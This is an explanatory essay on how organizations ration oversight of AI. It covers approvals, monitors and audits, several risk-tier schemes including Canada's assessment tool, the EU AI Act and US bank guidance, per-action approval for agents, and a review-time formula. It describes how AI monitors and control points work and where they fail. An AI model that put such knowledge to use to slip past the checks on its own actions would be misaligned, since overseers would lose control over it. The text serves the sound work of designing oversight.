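# Budgeting oversight of AI: how much checking each task should get

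## What oversight of AI consists of and why it has to be rationed

Oversight of an AI system is any checking of its work, by people or by other software, before, during or after the work takes effect. Examples include a caseworker reading an AI-drafted letter before it goes out, a program monitoring an AI system as it edits a database, and an inspector reviewing fifty of last month's decisions. Organizations oversee AI because it makes mistakes, some of which are far harder to fix later than to catch in time.

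Checking AI output takes time that reviewers could spend on other documents, uses computing power when software does it, and delays work that needs a signature. An organization that uses AI on any significant scale cannot check all of the output thoroughly, so it rations its checking, whether or not anyone has decided how. Budgeting oversight means deciding openly how much checking each kind of task should get, based on how often the AI gets it wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

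The two main ways to check AI are reviews and monitors. In a review, a person examines one AI output or action. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that automatically checks another AI system's outputs or actions.

### Before, during and after the work

The timing of a check matters most where an AI system takes actions as well as writing text. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) survey research on AI agents, which call other programs, operate websites or control equipment over many steps. They describe a range of authority from making recommendations, through taking reversible actions under approval, to directly changing the outside world. The more authority an organization gives an agent, the less it can undo if it checks the agent's work late.

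Approval means that the AI system proposes an action, such as a payment, a letter or a code change, and nothing happens until somebody accepts it. This can prevent more than any later check because it can stop harm that nobody could reverse, such as money sent to a fraudster. It takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time for every item, including the many that are fine. It also catches only what is visible in the item, so a reviewer can approve fifty steps that each look reasonable but add up to a wrong result.

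Checking also makes tasks wait, and the delay is easy to underestimate. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat a reviewing team as a queue in which tasks arrive at random and compete for the same reviewers. Under the standard queueing formula they use, waiting time rises much faster than workload. With the same mix of tasks, a team that is busy 90 percent of the time keeps tasks waiting more than twice as long as one that is busy 80 percent of the time. At 95 percent, the wait is nearly five times as long as at 80 percent. Waits are longer still when some tasks take much more time than others. This tends to happen with AI work, because most drafts need a quick look while a few come back later needing long repairs.

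Monitoring happens while the work is under way. It mainly uses computing power, because a monitor typically reads every step. It takes a person's time only when it escalates an action, meaning that it passes the action to a person for a decision. Monitoring can stop an error partway through. If an AI system is sending a thousand letters with the wrong benefit rate and a monitor flags the error at the fortieth, 40 people receive a wrong letter instead of 1,000. Stopping late does little harm where the organization can roll the work back, as with code under version control. Elsewhere, much depends on whether someone notices and reacts in time, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". A monitor can also hold an action until it has scored it, in which case software does the approving. The timing of a check is therefore a separate choice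 from who or what performs it.

An audit is a thorough check, after the fact, of a sample chosen by a stated rule, such as 50 benefit decisions drawn at random each month. An auditor may spend an hour on a file that an approving reviewer would finish in five minutes, but audits cover few files and do not delay the work. An audit comes too late to stop the errors it finds from taking effect, but it can limit the damage. An agency that discovers a wrongful refusal in the second month can restore the payments before the tenth month. Audits are mostly useful for preventing later errors. If nearly all the wrong decisions involve self-employed claimants, the agency knows to focus its approval reviews on those claims. An auditor can also use evidence that did not exist earlier, such as appeals and complaints, which often come from people who, as Zhu and Cai point out, neither commissioned nor operated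 the system.

### Stakes, error rates and escaped errors

Suppose an AI system swaps two digits and writes a monthly income of $2,140 as $2,410. If the mistake is in the notes of a staff meeting, a colleague corrects it or nobody ever uses the figure. In a benefit decision, the same mistake can put a household over the income limit. The agency refuses the claim, the household falls behind on rent, and several people spend hours on an appeal, which won't restore the home if the household has already lost it.

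The notes and the decisions could have the same error rate, meaning the share of AI outputs of one kind that are wrong before any checking, but their stakes differ. The stakes are the loss from one escaped error (an error that passes all checks and takes effect) minus what it would have cost to repair if someone had caught it. A caught error still needs fixing, so checking saves only the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the system gets 2 in every 100 figures wrong in both places, and that the stakes are $5 for a meeting note and $2,000 for a benefit decision. A thousand unchecked notes then lose the office $100, and a thousand unchecked decisions lose it $40,000. If the office spends five minutes checking each of these documents, half its checking time goes to the notes, where it can save at most $100.

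When errors are rare enough, checking may not be worthwhile even if a single error would do harm, so a reviewer who misjudges the error rate will check too much or too little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this by having reviewers check drafts of a client brief with a true error rate of 30 percent. The prompt said that a wrong figure that reached the client would cause 600 minutes of later work. Some reviewers were told the true error rate, and others were told it was 3 percent. Those given the true rate looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figures reached the client. Those given the false rate looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs. They spent 21 fewer minutes checking each draft, but the errors they missed added an average of 135 minutes of later work per draft. Reviewers in the study corrected the wrong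 figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it, so lack of ability was not the problem.

In that test the reviewers could have looked and didn't. At larger volumes an organization may not have the people to look at all.

### Two costs that move at different speeds

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this shortage will get worse as AI improves. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work.) They describe every task by two costs, one for automating it and one for verifying the result, and claim that the first falls much faster.

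The cost to automate a task rises with its complexity, meaning how many subtle things determine whether an answer is right. The cost falls with the available computing power multiplied by the stock of knowledge the system can draw on, which includes public knowledge and a firm's own records. Computing power and recorded knowledge are both growing, so the cost drops quickly for hard tasks as well as easy ones.

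The cost to verify depends on an expert's pay, how long it takes to learn the true outcome, and the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, when the code fails to compile, while an investor in young companies may wait years. Experience shortens the wait because a seasoned expert can foresee the outcome. But seasoned experts charge more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive as they gain experience. Cheaper computing does not by itself lower the cost to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect it to raise the cost, since AI takes over the junior work through which people become experts.

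In this account, a firm automates a task when the machine costs less than the worker. It can afford to verify the task when verification costs less than the most it is willing to pay for safety. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become worth automating but remain too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone" and predict that firms will deploy AI there anyway, with nobody verifying the output. This is "privately rational", because the firm keeps the savings while much of the loss from errors falls on others. Expert checking would then concentrate where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in health care or finance, and even there experts would shift from examining everything to examining samples. In an interview with Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini likened the result to technical debt,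 the shortcuts in software that somebody has to fix later.

The model is theoretical. Catalini and colleagues chose the shapes of the two curves and derived the consequences, without estimating either curve from data, and they take wages, safety budgets and the growth of computing as given. They also assume that verification costs more the longer the truth takes to come out, which fits everyday work poorly because the two are often unrelated. A wrong income in a benefit decision might stay hidden for a year, yet a reviewer with the payslip can find it in minutes. They reply that an expert's fee mainly pays for someone to take responsibility for the outcome, and that the minutes of inspection are a small part of it. That is persuasive for corporate strategy but much less so for work that can be checked against a document. They also allow for whole fields, such as mathematical proofs and protein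 structures, where checking an answer is far easier than producing it. So the gap probably opens at very different speeds in different tasks, and in some it may not open at all.

Evidence from one company fits the general direction. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm supplied logs of 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to the codebase) but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI, and by April 2026 the engineers had roughly met it. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without a comment.

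The effect on quality is less clear. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after release. The automated reviewers may have compensated for the reduced scrutiny, or the changes may have been good enough to need less of it. Defects that take longer to appear may also not have surfaced yet. The firm was an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on its developers' use of AI tools, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output and review load.

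Bartolucci and Vivo offer a reason why even conscientious, rested reviewers would check less under such pressure. When a queue is long, every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so it makes sense to let more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unread and to spend less time on the risky ones too. Their model, like that of Catalini and colleagues, is theoretical. It also implies that AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing the drafts and repairing the errors that get through takes less human time than doing the work by hand. Any office can test this condition against its own records.

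### How much working time checking takes

Nobody has good measurements of how many hours organizations spend checking AI output. The available figures come mostly from surveys that software vendors paid for.

The highest figure is for finance. In February 2026 the research firm IDC interviewed 2,275 senior finance staff by telephone, at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. *Finance leaders demand AI transparency as 71% reject unexplained decisions* (2026) reports that they spend nearly 13 hours a week "reconstructing, validating, and defending" what AI gives them, and that 19 percent spend 30 hours or more. Sage, which sells accounting software and promotes its own AI as easy to verify, commissioned the study. It is hard to believe that almost a fifth of senior finance staff spend most of their working week this way. Some may have counted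 their team's time, or financial controls that predate AI.

A broader survey gives a much lower number. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the research arm of Glean, which sells workplace AI, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) also reports that they spend 6.4 hours a week making AI usable. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* attributes 2.2 of those hours to supervising output, 1.7 to debugging mistakes and 2.3 to supplying the AI with background, so a fairer estimate of the time spent checking is between two and four hours a week. Of the same respondents, 41 percent said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they could not explain if asked, and 12 percent said they knowingly pass on output they believe is wrong.

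Averages like these hide how unevenly people use AI. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 55 percent of workers do not use AI regularly, and that the 9 percent who save eight or more hours a week account for over half of the hours saved. The survey covered time saved, not checking, but checking is probably not spread much more evenly. All three surveys also rest on people's own estimates, which can be badly off. *Counting the Bandages* cites a trial by the evaluation group METR in which software developers misjudged their speedup from AI by about 40 percentage points. An organization that wants to know how much time its checking takes will therefore have to measure it.

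### What a budget has to decide

An organization with limited capacity for checking must first decide which tasks to check. The law settles part of this by sorting some AI uses into risk tiers and requiring the same minimum oversight for every use in a tier. Most office work falls outside such rules, so the organization has to judge the stakes itself.

How thoroughly to check each item is a separate decision. A reviewer can skim a benefit decision for a minute or compare every figure in it with the claimant's papers, but usually finds fewer errors in the later minutes than in the early ones. The decision also depends on who or what does the checking. A monitor can read everything at a low cost per item, while a specialist can read very little and costs much more per item. The two are likely to miss different things.

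Finally, someone has to decide when to change the allocation. One that made sense in spring can be wrong by autumn if a supplier updates its model, a new kind of claimant starts to apply, or an audit finds six errors where the office expected one.

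## Rating the stakes: risk tiers in law and in practice

An official can assign an AI system to a risk tier before anyone knows its error rate. The tier then serves as a proxy for the stakes, and how accurate it is depends on what goes into the rating.

Canada's federal government has published its method in enough detail that anyone can calculate a rating themselves. Its departments must rate any automated system that makes or supports an "administrative decision", one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The rule covers about 97 institutions, but not the tax agency, which is exempt under its own statute. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system needs a rating even if an officer makes the final decision. Software therefore needs one if it summarizes a claimant's file for the officer who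 decides on eligibility, but not if it only summarizes a news article for colleagues. Of the two documents with the swapped digits, only the benefit decision would need a rating.

### How Canada scores a system

The rating comes from a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. In the May 2026 version, officials first answer 65 questions about risk, for a raw score of up to 169 points. Questions about the data the system uses account for up to 55 points. Questions about its impact, including how long the effects of a decision last and whether they are reversible, account for up to 52. The rest cover the project (up to 22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

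Officials then answer 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. These cover topics including whom the department consulted, what it did to keep biased data out, what audit trail the system leaves and how a client can challenge a decision. If the mitigation score reaches 80 percent of the maximum, the department takes 15 percent off the raw score. Since 80 percent of 77 is 61.6, a project needs at least 62 mitigation points to get any deduction.

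Finally, officials express the score as a percentage of 169 and read off the level. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25 percent, Level II (moderate) from 26 to 50 percent, Level III (high) from 51 to 75 percent, and Level IV (very high) from 76 percent up.

A hypothetical system that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit has a raw score of 90 points, which is 53 percent of 169 and puts it in Level III. If the department has also earned 62 mitigation points, the score falls by 13.5 to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the system drops to Level II. The deduction moves any project with a raw score between about 86 and 99 from Level III to Level II.

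The weights matter as much as the cut-offs. A system that scored the maximum on impact and type of decision, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36 percent. That would place it at Level II, even though its decisions do as much harm as the questionnaire can record. A real system with such grave effects would almost certainly score points for its data and clients too. Still, less than a third of the available points measure how much an error would harm someone. Most of the rest concern how likely trouble is or how sensitive the material is. The score therefore combines the stakes with something like the error rate, and a department cannot recover either one from the total.

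It is debatable whether mitigation should lower the level at all. A quick and easy appeal reduces the loss from a wrong refusal, and clean data reduces the number of wrong refusals, so a department with both has some claim to lighter rules. The deduction also gives departments a reason to do this work early. But consulting stakeholders earns points as well, and it is much less obvious that a consultation makes any particular refusal less harmful. Oddly, the deduction also gives the riskiest projects the most credit for the same measures, taking 7.5 points off a project that scored 50 and 22.5 points off one that scored 150.

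### What a lower level changes

The disability-benefit system's drop from Level III to Level II does not change its minimum peer review, in which outside experts examine the system before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one qualified expert and one report at both levels. Only Level IV has a higher minimum, of two experts and two independent reports.

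The main difference between the levels is who makes the final decision. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system at Level I or II may issue decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the department must also define earlier points in the process where people step in. A draft revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), keeps this division but adds that, at the lower levels, people should take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. The 2026 version of the assessment tool still requires more human involvement at higher levels.

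Suppose the department makes 10,000 of these benefit decisions a month and an officer needs five minutes to make each one properly. Level III would then require 833 officer-hours a month, the work of more than five full-time staff, while Level II would require none. A single mitigation point, the 62nd, can determine which level applies.

Level II also omits some smaller duties. In the 2023 text, staff who work with a Level III system must complete training courses, while at Level II the department only has to provide documentation. The department's most senior official must approve a Level III system before it goes live, but not a Level II system. The 2024 draft narrows this gap by requiring an assistant deputy minister, the official responsible for the program, to approve systems at the lower levels.

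### Answers nobody knows

When officials filling in the Canadian questionnaire don't know an answer, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells them to "select the lowest score option for the question". Only six points' worth of unknown answers would lower the disability-benefit system's score from 90 to 84, which is just under 50 percent and therefore Level II, without any mitigation.

This rule runs against common sense, since not knowing how a system works is a reason to watch it more closely. It matters most for software bought from a supplier. A department that built its own system can say whether the algorithm goes on learning in use and where the data came from, but one that bought its system may have to mark both as unknown, which lowers its score. The rule does have a practical purpose, because officials first complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when much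 is undecided. If every gap counted as the worst case, nearly all projects would start at a high level and the team would learn little from the early rating.

The department must complete the assessment again before launch and publish the result. Peer reviewers must begin by checking the answers against the documents and confirming the level. The Government of Canada tells them not to continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancy that would change the assessment. This is a serious check because the reviewers come from outside the project and can see the evidence. But peer review starts at Level II, so a Level II system wrongly scored as Level I doesn't get the review that would have caught the mistake.

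### Bank models: how wrong and how much it matters

When American bank regulators rate models, they keep separate the two things the Canadian score adds together. The Federal Reserve issued its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A model here means a statistical, economic or financial method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula for predicting which borrowers will default.

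A bank judges each model's *inherent risk*, roughly how likely the model is to be wrong, from its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its inputs. It separately judges the model's *materiality* from its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's business decisions, and the bank can often measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgment, and a model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement is generally more material than one that does not. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. More material models warrant "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight".

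This is closer to what a checking budget needs. On an additive questionnaire, a simple model that prices half a bank's mortgages might get the same total as a complicated one that forecasts demand in the staff canteen, though an error in the first would cost far more. But SR 26-2 is less precise because it has no points, cut-offs or fixed number of levels, so two banks can put the same model in different classes and both be following the guidance. The regulators also deliberately made it unenforceable. They state that they will not criticize a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices, and they expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

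It also leaves out the AI that most offices now use. A footnote excludes generative AI, which writes text or produces images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's credit-scoring formula is therefore within scope, but the assistant that drafts its letters to borrowers is not. The bank is supposed to use its own risk-management practices to choose suitable controls for the assistant. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

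### The European Union's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by what people use them for. A system can be classed as high-risk because it serves a use listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, or because it is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, usually as a safety component.

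A company that supplies a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it while it runs, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Organizations that use the system must assign competent, trained people to oversee it. With minor exceptions, the Act does not fix how many outputs those people must review or how long they should spend on each. An employer that uses such a system to screen 50,000 job applications must have someone who can overrule it, but must decide for itself how many rejections that person reads. Canada's rule is blunter but easier to budget for, because at Level III a person makes every final decision.

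Neither the supplier's duty nor the user's applies yet. Amendments in force since July 27, 2026 moved the date for the Annex III uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. An Annex III system on the market before the new date comes under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the systems are not modified. A private employer could therefore buy a screening tool in November 2027, leave it essentially unchanged, and stay outside the high-risk duties for years.

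A supplier can also conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it serves a listed use, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The supplier must write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but reduced the information suppliers have to register.

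A single boundary separates only two levels of risk. The EDPS (2026), the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, recommends a more gradual scale in its checklist for automated decisions, with "formalised, robust, and fail-safe" oversight where the risk to people is high and lighter approaches where it is lower.

### Five schemes compared

US federal agencies also sort their uses of AI into two tiers. A memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21 of April 2025, calls an AI use "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing.

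Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority takes a different approach in its governance framework for agentic AI. It asks organizations to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval, so they rate individual actions and don't have to rate the system as a whole.

| Scheme | What it rates | Who does the rating | What oversight follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat) | A system that makes or supports decisions about people's rights or interests | The department that uses it; outside experts check the answers from Level II up | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV; peer review from Level II |
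| US bank guidance SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve) | A statistical or financial model, excluding generative and agentic AI | The bank | More rigorous testing and monitoring for more material models; not enforceable |
| EU AI Act | A use of AI, or AI in a regulated product | The supplier, using the Act's lists | People able to override and stop the system, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | An agency's use of AI | The agency | Testing, monitoring, operator training and human oversight, unless waived |
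| Singapore's agent framework | An action by an AI agent | The organization that deploys the agent | A person's approval at checkpoints the organization defines |

In every row, stricter oversight would raise costs for the organization that does the rating, either directly or by making its product more expensive to sell.

### Why agents need a rating for each action

Rating a whole system works fairly well when the system does one thing. A benefit calculator, for example, produces only benefit decisions, though some matter more than others. A single rating suits an AI agent less well, because an agent can do a dozen different things in a morning.

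Imagine an agent that handles supplier accounts for a company. Asked to sort out an unpaid invoice, it searches the mailbox, opens the contract, compares two dates, drafts a note, changes the supplier's bank details, pays $18,000 and deletes what it takes to be a duplicate record. Suppose the whole session comes to 40 steps. If the company puts the agent in a high tier and requires approval for everything, somebody has to approve 40 steps, nearly all of them harmless. If it puts the agent in a low tier, the payment goes out unseen. With a rating for each action, a person approves the change of bank details, the payment and the deletion, and the agent gets on with the other 37 steps. At one minute per approval, that is three minutes of a person's time instead of 40, and each of the three minutes goes to a step that could do real damage. (These figures are illustrative.)

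Reversibility is the most common criterion in guidance for agents. Singapore's framework lists irreversible actions among the triggers for human approval, along with high-stakes decisions, behavior unusual for the agent, and limits set by the user. Another common criterion is sensitivity, which covers actions involving personal data, money, passwords or private correspondence. An organization also needs to consider an action's reach, meaning how many people or records it affects, much as a bank considers exposure when it rates a model.

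Some companies have built such ratings into their products. When OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, users had to confirm actions with consequences in the outside world. They also had to watch the agent work on sensitive sites such as email. The agent declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's tools for building agents let a company choose between a yes-or-no approval and handing control to a person, who can correct details before the action goes ahead, such as a wrong account number on an otherwise correct payment.

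Actions are hard to rate because the same command can be trivial or grave depending on its contents. "Send email" might mean a reminder to one colleague or a notice of a price increase to 5,000 customers. A list of approved commands cannot distinguish the two, so the rating has to depend on the recipients, the amount or the number of records. Some actions can also be reversed only for a limited time. A change to a supplier's bank details is easy to undo on Tuesday, but if the weekly payment run goes out on Wednesday, the money may be with a fraudster by Thursday. The change should count as irreversible unless somebody will review it before the run.

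Ratings for single actions also miss harm that builds up over a sequence. An agent that reads a customer list, copies it into a spreadsheet and shares the spreadsheet with a contractor has caused a data breach in three modest steps. Somebody therefore has to rate certain combinations too, or set a monitor to watch the whole session. Two people may also rate the same action differently, and with hundreds of kinds of action to rate, they have many opportunities to disagree.

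An organization can sometimes lower an action's risk rating by changing the action so that errors can be stopped or reversed. If the agent moves a record to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting it, a mistake takes only a few minutes to fix. Holding a payment overnight before it leaves the bank gives somebody time to stop it. Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them as a unit. For frequent actions, building these safeguards once will often take less work than having a reviewer approve each action.

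### Where tiers misdirect effort

The loss from an error rises gradually from one task to the next, but the minimum oversight in a tiered scheme rises in steps. In Canada, a system with 84 points and one with 87 are practically the same, yet only the second needs a person to make every final decision, so the minimum must be wrong for at least one of them. Adding levels would make each step smaller but create more boundaries to argue over. Tasks within a level can also differ greatly. A Level III system might issue parking permits to disabled drivers or decide who may enter the country, and the same minimum would apply to both.

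Tier boundaries also give departments an incentive to underrate their systems. A department two points above a boundary can save thousands of officer-hours a year by finding a milder answer to one question, and its own officials choose the answer. They can do this without lying, by calling an effect "short-term", marking an awkward question as unknown, or splitting one system into three narrow ones that each look harmless. It is difficult to know how often this happens, because a score that is too low looks the same on paper as a correct one. Publication, peer review and the EU's written justifications all make it riskier. The Federal Reserve recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the people who built the model and have enough standing to force a change. This is probably more effective than publication alone, since few members of the public will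 read an impact assessment closely enough to notice a wrong answer.

Losses from low-tier tasks can also add up. In the earlier illustration, an unchecked meeting note lost the office 10 cents on average and an unchecked benefit decision lost it $40. At those rates, 400,000 unchecked notes lose as much as 1,000 unchecked decisions. A large organization could easily produce 400,000 routine documents a month across dozens of small tasks, each correctly rated as trivial, with no one responsible for the total loss. Errors can also increase in all of those tasks at once if they run on the same language model and the supplier releases a faulty update. SR 26-2 advises banks to judge risk "both individually and in aggregate" and to look for models that share assumptions, data or methods.

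A large total justifies measures that cost about the same whether there are 4,000 notes or 400,000, such as correcting the AI's instructions or testing a new version of the model before switching to it. It doesn't justify having reviewers read the notes, because spending five minutes to save 10 cents isn't worthwhile however many notes there are. If a $3,000 fix cut the error rate in the notes from 2 percent to 1 percent, it would save $20,000 over 400,000 notes. A tiered scheme that looks at each task alone would never lead anyone to make this fix, because no single task is large enough to justify spending $3,000.

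### Why organizations use tiers anyway

The main defense of tiers is that calculating how much checking a task needs requires numbers people do not have. For a benefit decision, an agency would need an error rate, the loss from a wrong refusal and an estimate of how long reviewers take to find a mistake. A new system has no record that would supply the error rate. The loss includes harms such as a family's eviction, which reasonable people would value very differently. A department can instead answer 106 questions in a few meetings, and the answers are mostly facts that somebody else can check, such as whether the system uses personal information.

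A crude rule that outsiders can verify may well protect people better than a refined one that only the department understands, because the crude rule is easier to enforce. An inspector can find out within a day whether a person makes the final decisions in a Level III system. Finding out whether a department's estimate of $2,000 per wrong refusal was honest would take far longer, and a department that wanted to check less could always find an economist to defend an estimate of $200.

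Tiers also protect people whose losses the organization doesn't bear. A company that rejects a good job applicant through an AI error usually loses very little, because it hires someone else, while the applicant may lose a year's income. A legal minimum makes the company pay for some checking anyway. For public decisions, fairness is a further reason for tiers, separate from cost. Canadian law requires fairer procedures the more a decision affects someone's rights, and a claimant is entitled to them even if the error rate is tiny.

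These arguments support using tiers to set a minimum level of checking, but not spending the same effort on everything above that minimum. In the disability-benefit system at Level III, an officer has to make every final decision but doesn't have to spend five minutes on each. A wrongly granted claim costs the agency some money, part of which it may recover, while a claimant who is wrongly refused can lose their home. The agency could follow the rule and still spend two minutes on a straightforward approval and twenty on a refusal, if it could work out which cases are worth the extra time.

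## Working out how much checking one task is worth

Checking an item is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of checking. Factories have long applied this reasoning to the parts they buy. In *Out of the Crisis*, the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for it, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains with his examples. Under this rule, the factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. It inspects no parts if the share of bad ones is below that ratio, and all of them if the share is above it.

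In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent 30 cents testing each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to replace later. Testing would have saved money if more than 1 circuit in 100 were bad, but only 15 in 100,000 were. The company was wasting nearly 30 cents per circuit, or almost $18 on a television with 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking saved money if more than 1 transaction in 2,000 had a mistake. The actual rate was 1 in 1,000, so the store did best by checking every transaction.

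The rule assumes that the share of bad parts is stable. Deming therefore wanted companies that stopped inspecting to keep taking samples, in case a supplier's process went wrong. The hope was that suppliers would improve until full inspection became unnecessary. Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases in 1985 and found that full inspection saved money where the rule called for it, but that some of the processes never became good enough for inspection to stop.

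An office also has to decide how long a person should spend reviewing a claim decision. The reviewer can stop after two minutes or after sixty, and may miss the error either way, whereas a circuit test takes a fixed time and finds the fault.

### How long to look

*Counting the Bandages*, by the independent researcher Solomon Lijo, treats review as a search. Suppose an item contains one error, and a reviewer needs *a* minutes on average to find it. If the reviewer searches steadily and gets no better idea of where the error is, the chance of still having missed it after *V* minutes is e^(−V/a). With an average search time of 10 minutes, that chance is 37 percent after 10 minutes, 14 percent after 20 and 5 percent after 30. Each further ten minutes catches the same share of the remaining errors, and so fewer errors than the ten minutes before.

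The formula comes from Bernard Koopman's work on naval search. Koopman's *The Theory of Search* (1957) extended that work to the best way of distributing searching effort. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the formula by cutting a searcher's path into many short pieces scattered at random over the area. Each piece has a small chance of passing near the object, and multiplying the chances of missing it on every piece gives the exponential curve. Offices have another reason to expect diminishing returns. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) points out that early checks catch the obvious errors, while deeper checks require redoing calculations or consulting an expert.

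An item is wrong with probability *q*, so the chance that it still contains an error after *V* minutes of review is q·e^(−V/a). Such an error loses *L*, and review costs *w* a minute. The expected cost of an item is therefore

wV + qL·e^(−V/a)

One more minute adds *w* to the first term and takes about (qL/a)·e^(−V/a) off the second. That saving shrinks as the review goes on, and the reviewer should stop when it has fallen to *w*. Solving for *V* gives the best review time:

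V = a·ln(qL / wa)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which increases by only 0.69 when the number in brackets doubles. That number is the average loss from an unchecked item, *qL*, divided by the cost of an average search, *wa*. If *qL* is less than *wa*, which happens when *q* is below the review threshold *wa/L*, even the first minute of review costs more than it saves on average, so the best review time is zero.

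The threshold closely resembles Deming's ratio, as both divide the cost of checking by the cost of not having checked. The rule is Koopman's solution for a search with only one place to look, and Lijo does not claim that the mathematics is new.

### An illustrative firm

A hypothetical firm uses AI for four kinds of work: summarizing meetings, answering refund requests, changing the software that runs its live service, and drafting claim denials. A minute of a reviewer's time costs $1, including the value of the other work the reviewer would have done. All the figures are illustrative.

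| Task | Items a day | Error rate (q) | Stakes (L) | Search time (a) | Review threshold | Best review time | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 2,000 | 5% | $10 | 5 min | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Refund replies | 500 | 4% | $300 | 4 min | 1.33% | 4.4 min | 2,197 |
| Production code changes | 60 | 5% | $20,000 | 15 min | 0.075% | 63 min | 3,780 |
| Claim denials | 40 | 3% | $5,000 | 10 min | 0.2% | 27 min | 1,083 |
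| Total | 2,600 | | | | | | 7,060 |

For a claim denial, the average loss without review is 3 percent of $5,000, or $150, and an average search costs $10. The ratio is 15, and its natural logarithm is 2.7. Multiplying that by ten minutes gives 27 minutes of checking.

The four error rates are nearly the same, but the review times range from zero to more than an hour. About 100 wrong summaries go out every day, and the firm is right not to review summaries, because the errors cost it $1,000 and any amount of review would cost more than it saved. The 60 code changes, about 2 percent of the items, take more than half of the reviewers' time.

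The firm would lose $73,000 a day to errors if it reviewed nothing. With the review times in the table, it spends $7,060 a day on reviewers and still loses $4,300 to errors. The 7,060 minutes of review would occupy about 15 people for eight hours a day. If the firm has fewer reviewers, an extra minute of their time is worth more than $1, and the firm has to shorten every review.

The best review time depends on the logarithm of the stakes, so it grows much more slowly than the stakes do. If a critic persuades the firm that a wrongful denial costs $50,000, ten times the firm's estimate, the best review time rises from 27 minutes to 50. People who disagree widely about how bad an error is may therefore be much closer on how long somebody should look for it.

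### Better AI and easier checking

Substituting the best review time into q·e^(−V/a) gives the share of items that still go out wrong. The error rate cancels, leaving wa/L, which is also the review threshold. So for any task worth reviewing, that share does not depend on how good the AI is.

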